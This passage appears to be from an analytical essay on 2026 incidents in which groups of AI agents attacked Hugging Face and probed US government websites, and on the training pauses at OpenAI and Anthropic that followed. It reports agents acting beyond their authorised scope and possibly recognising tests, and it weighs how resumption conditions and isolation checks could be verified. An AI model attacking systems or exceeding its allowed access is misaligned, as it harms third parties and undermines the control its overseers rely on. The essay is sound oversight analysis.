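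Investigators can count messages and participants in the records, but they have to infer the agents' purpose from what the agents did and wrote. That part of the finding is weaker, and METR worded it more cautiously. One event also cannot show how often another group of agents would do the same. The 700 participants were in contact with each other, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. If OpenAI repeated the exercise 30 times with 1,200 agents each time and saw no attack, it would have tested 36,000 agents, but the upper limit on the chance of an attack per exercise would again be 9.5 percent. OpenAI would learn even less about how a large group behaves by testing single agents.

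OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer. On 26 August it published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, while the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. OpenAI restarted the large run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Outsiders could therefore read an account of the failure before the restart, which is more than many industries offer, but they had little time to challenge it.

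Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 9 September, Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident. This suggests that the first count of incidents was incomplete, and an operator needs a complete count to estimate a failure rate. It does not prove that the pause failed, because the date of a disclosure does not show when the incident happened.

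OpenAI stopped work again in September, this time more broadly. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a new incident on the 20th. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The difference matters because a remedy for one failure may not cover the other. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

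The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Like JPL's ratings, this condition emphasises the remedy, and it does not require OpenAI to explain everything the agents did. But the condition, as reported, includes no test, numerical threshold or approval by an outside body, so two people could look at the same safeguards and disagree about whether OpenAI had met it.

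A condition about context would be easier to check. The developer could state how many agents will run at once, which systems they can reach, and which combinations of these its tests have covered. An independent team could then confirm that the agents stay isolated from one another even when all 1,200 in a group try to make contact. The result would not depend on why the agents attacked Hugging Face or whether they could tell they were being tested.
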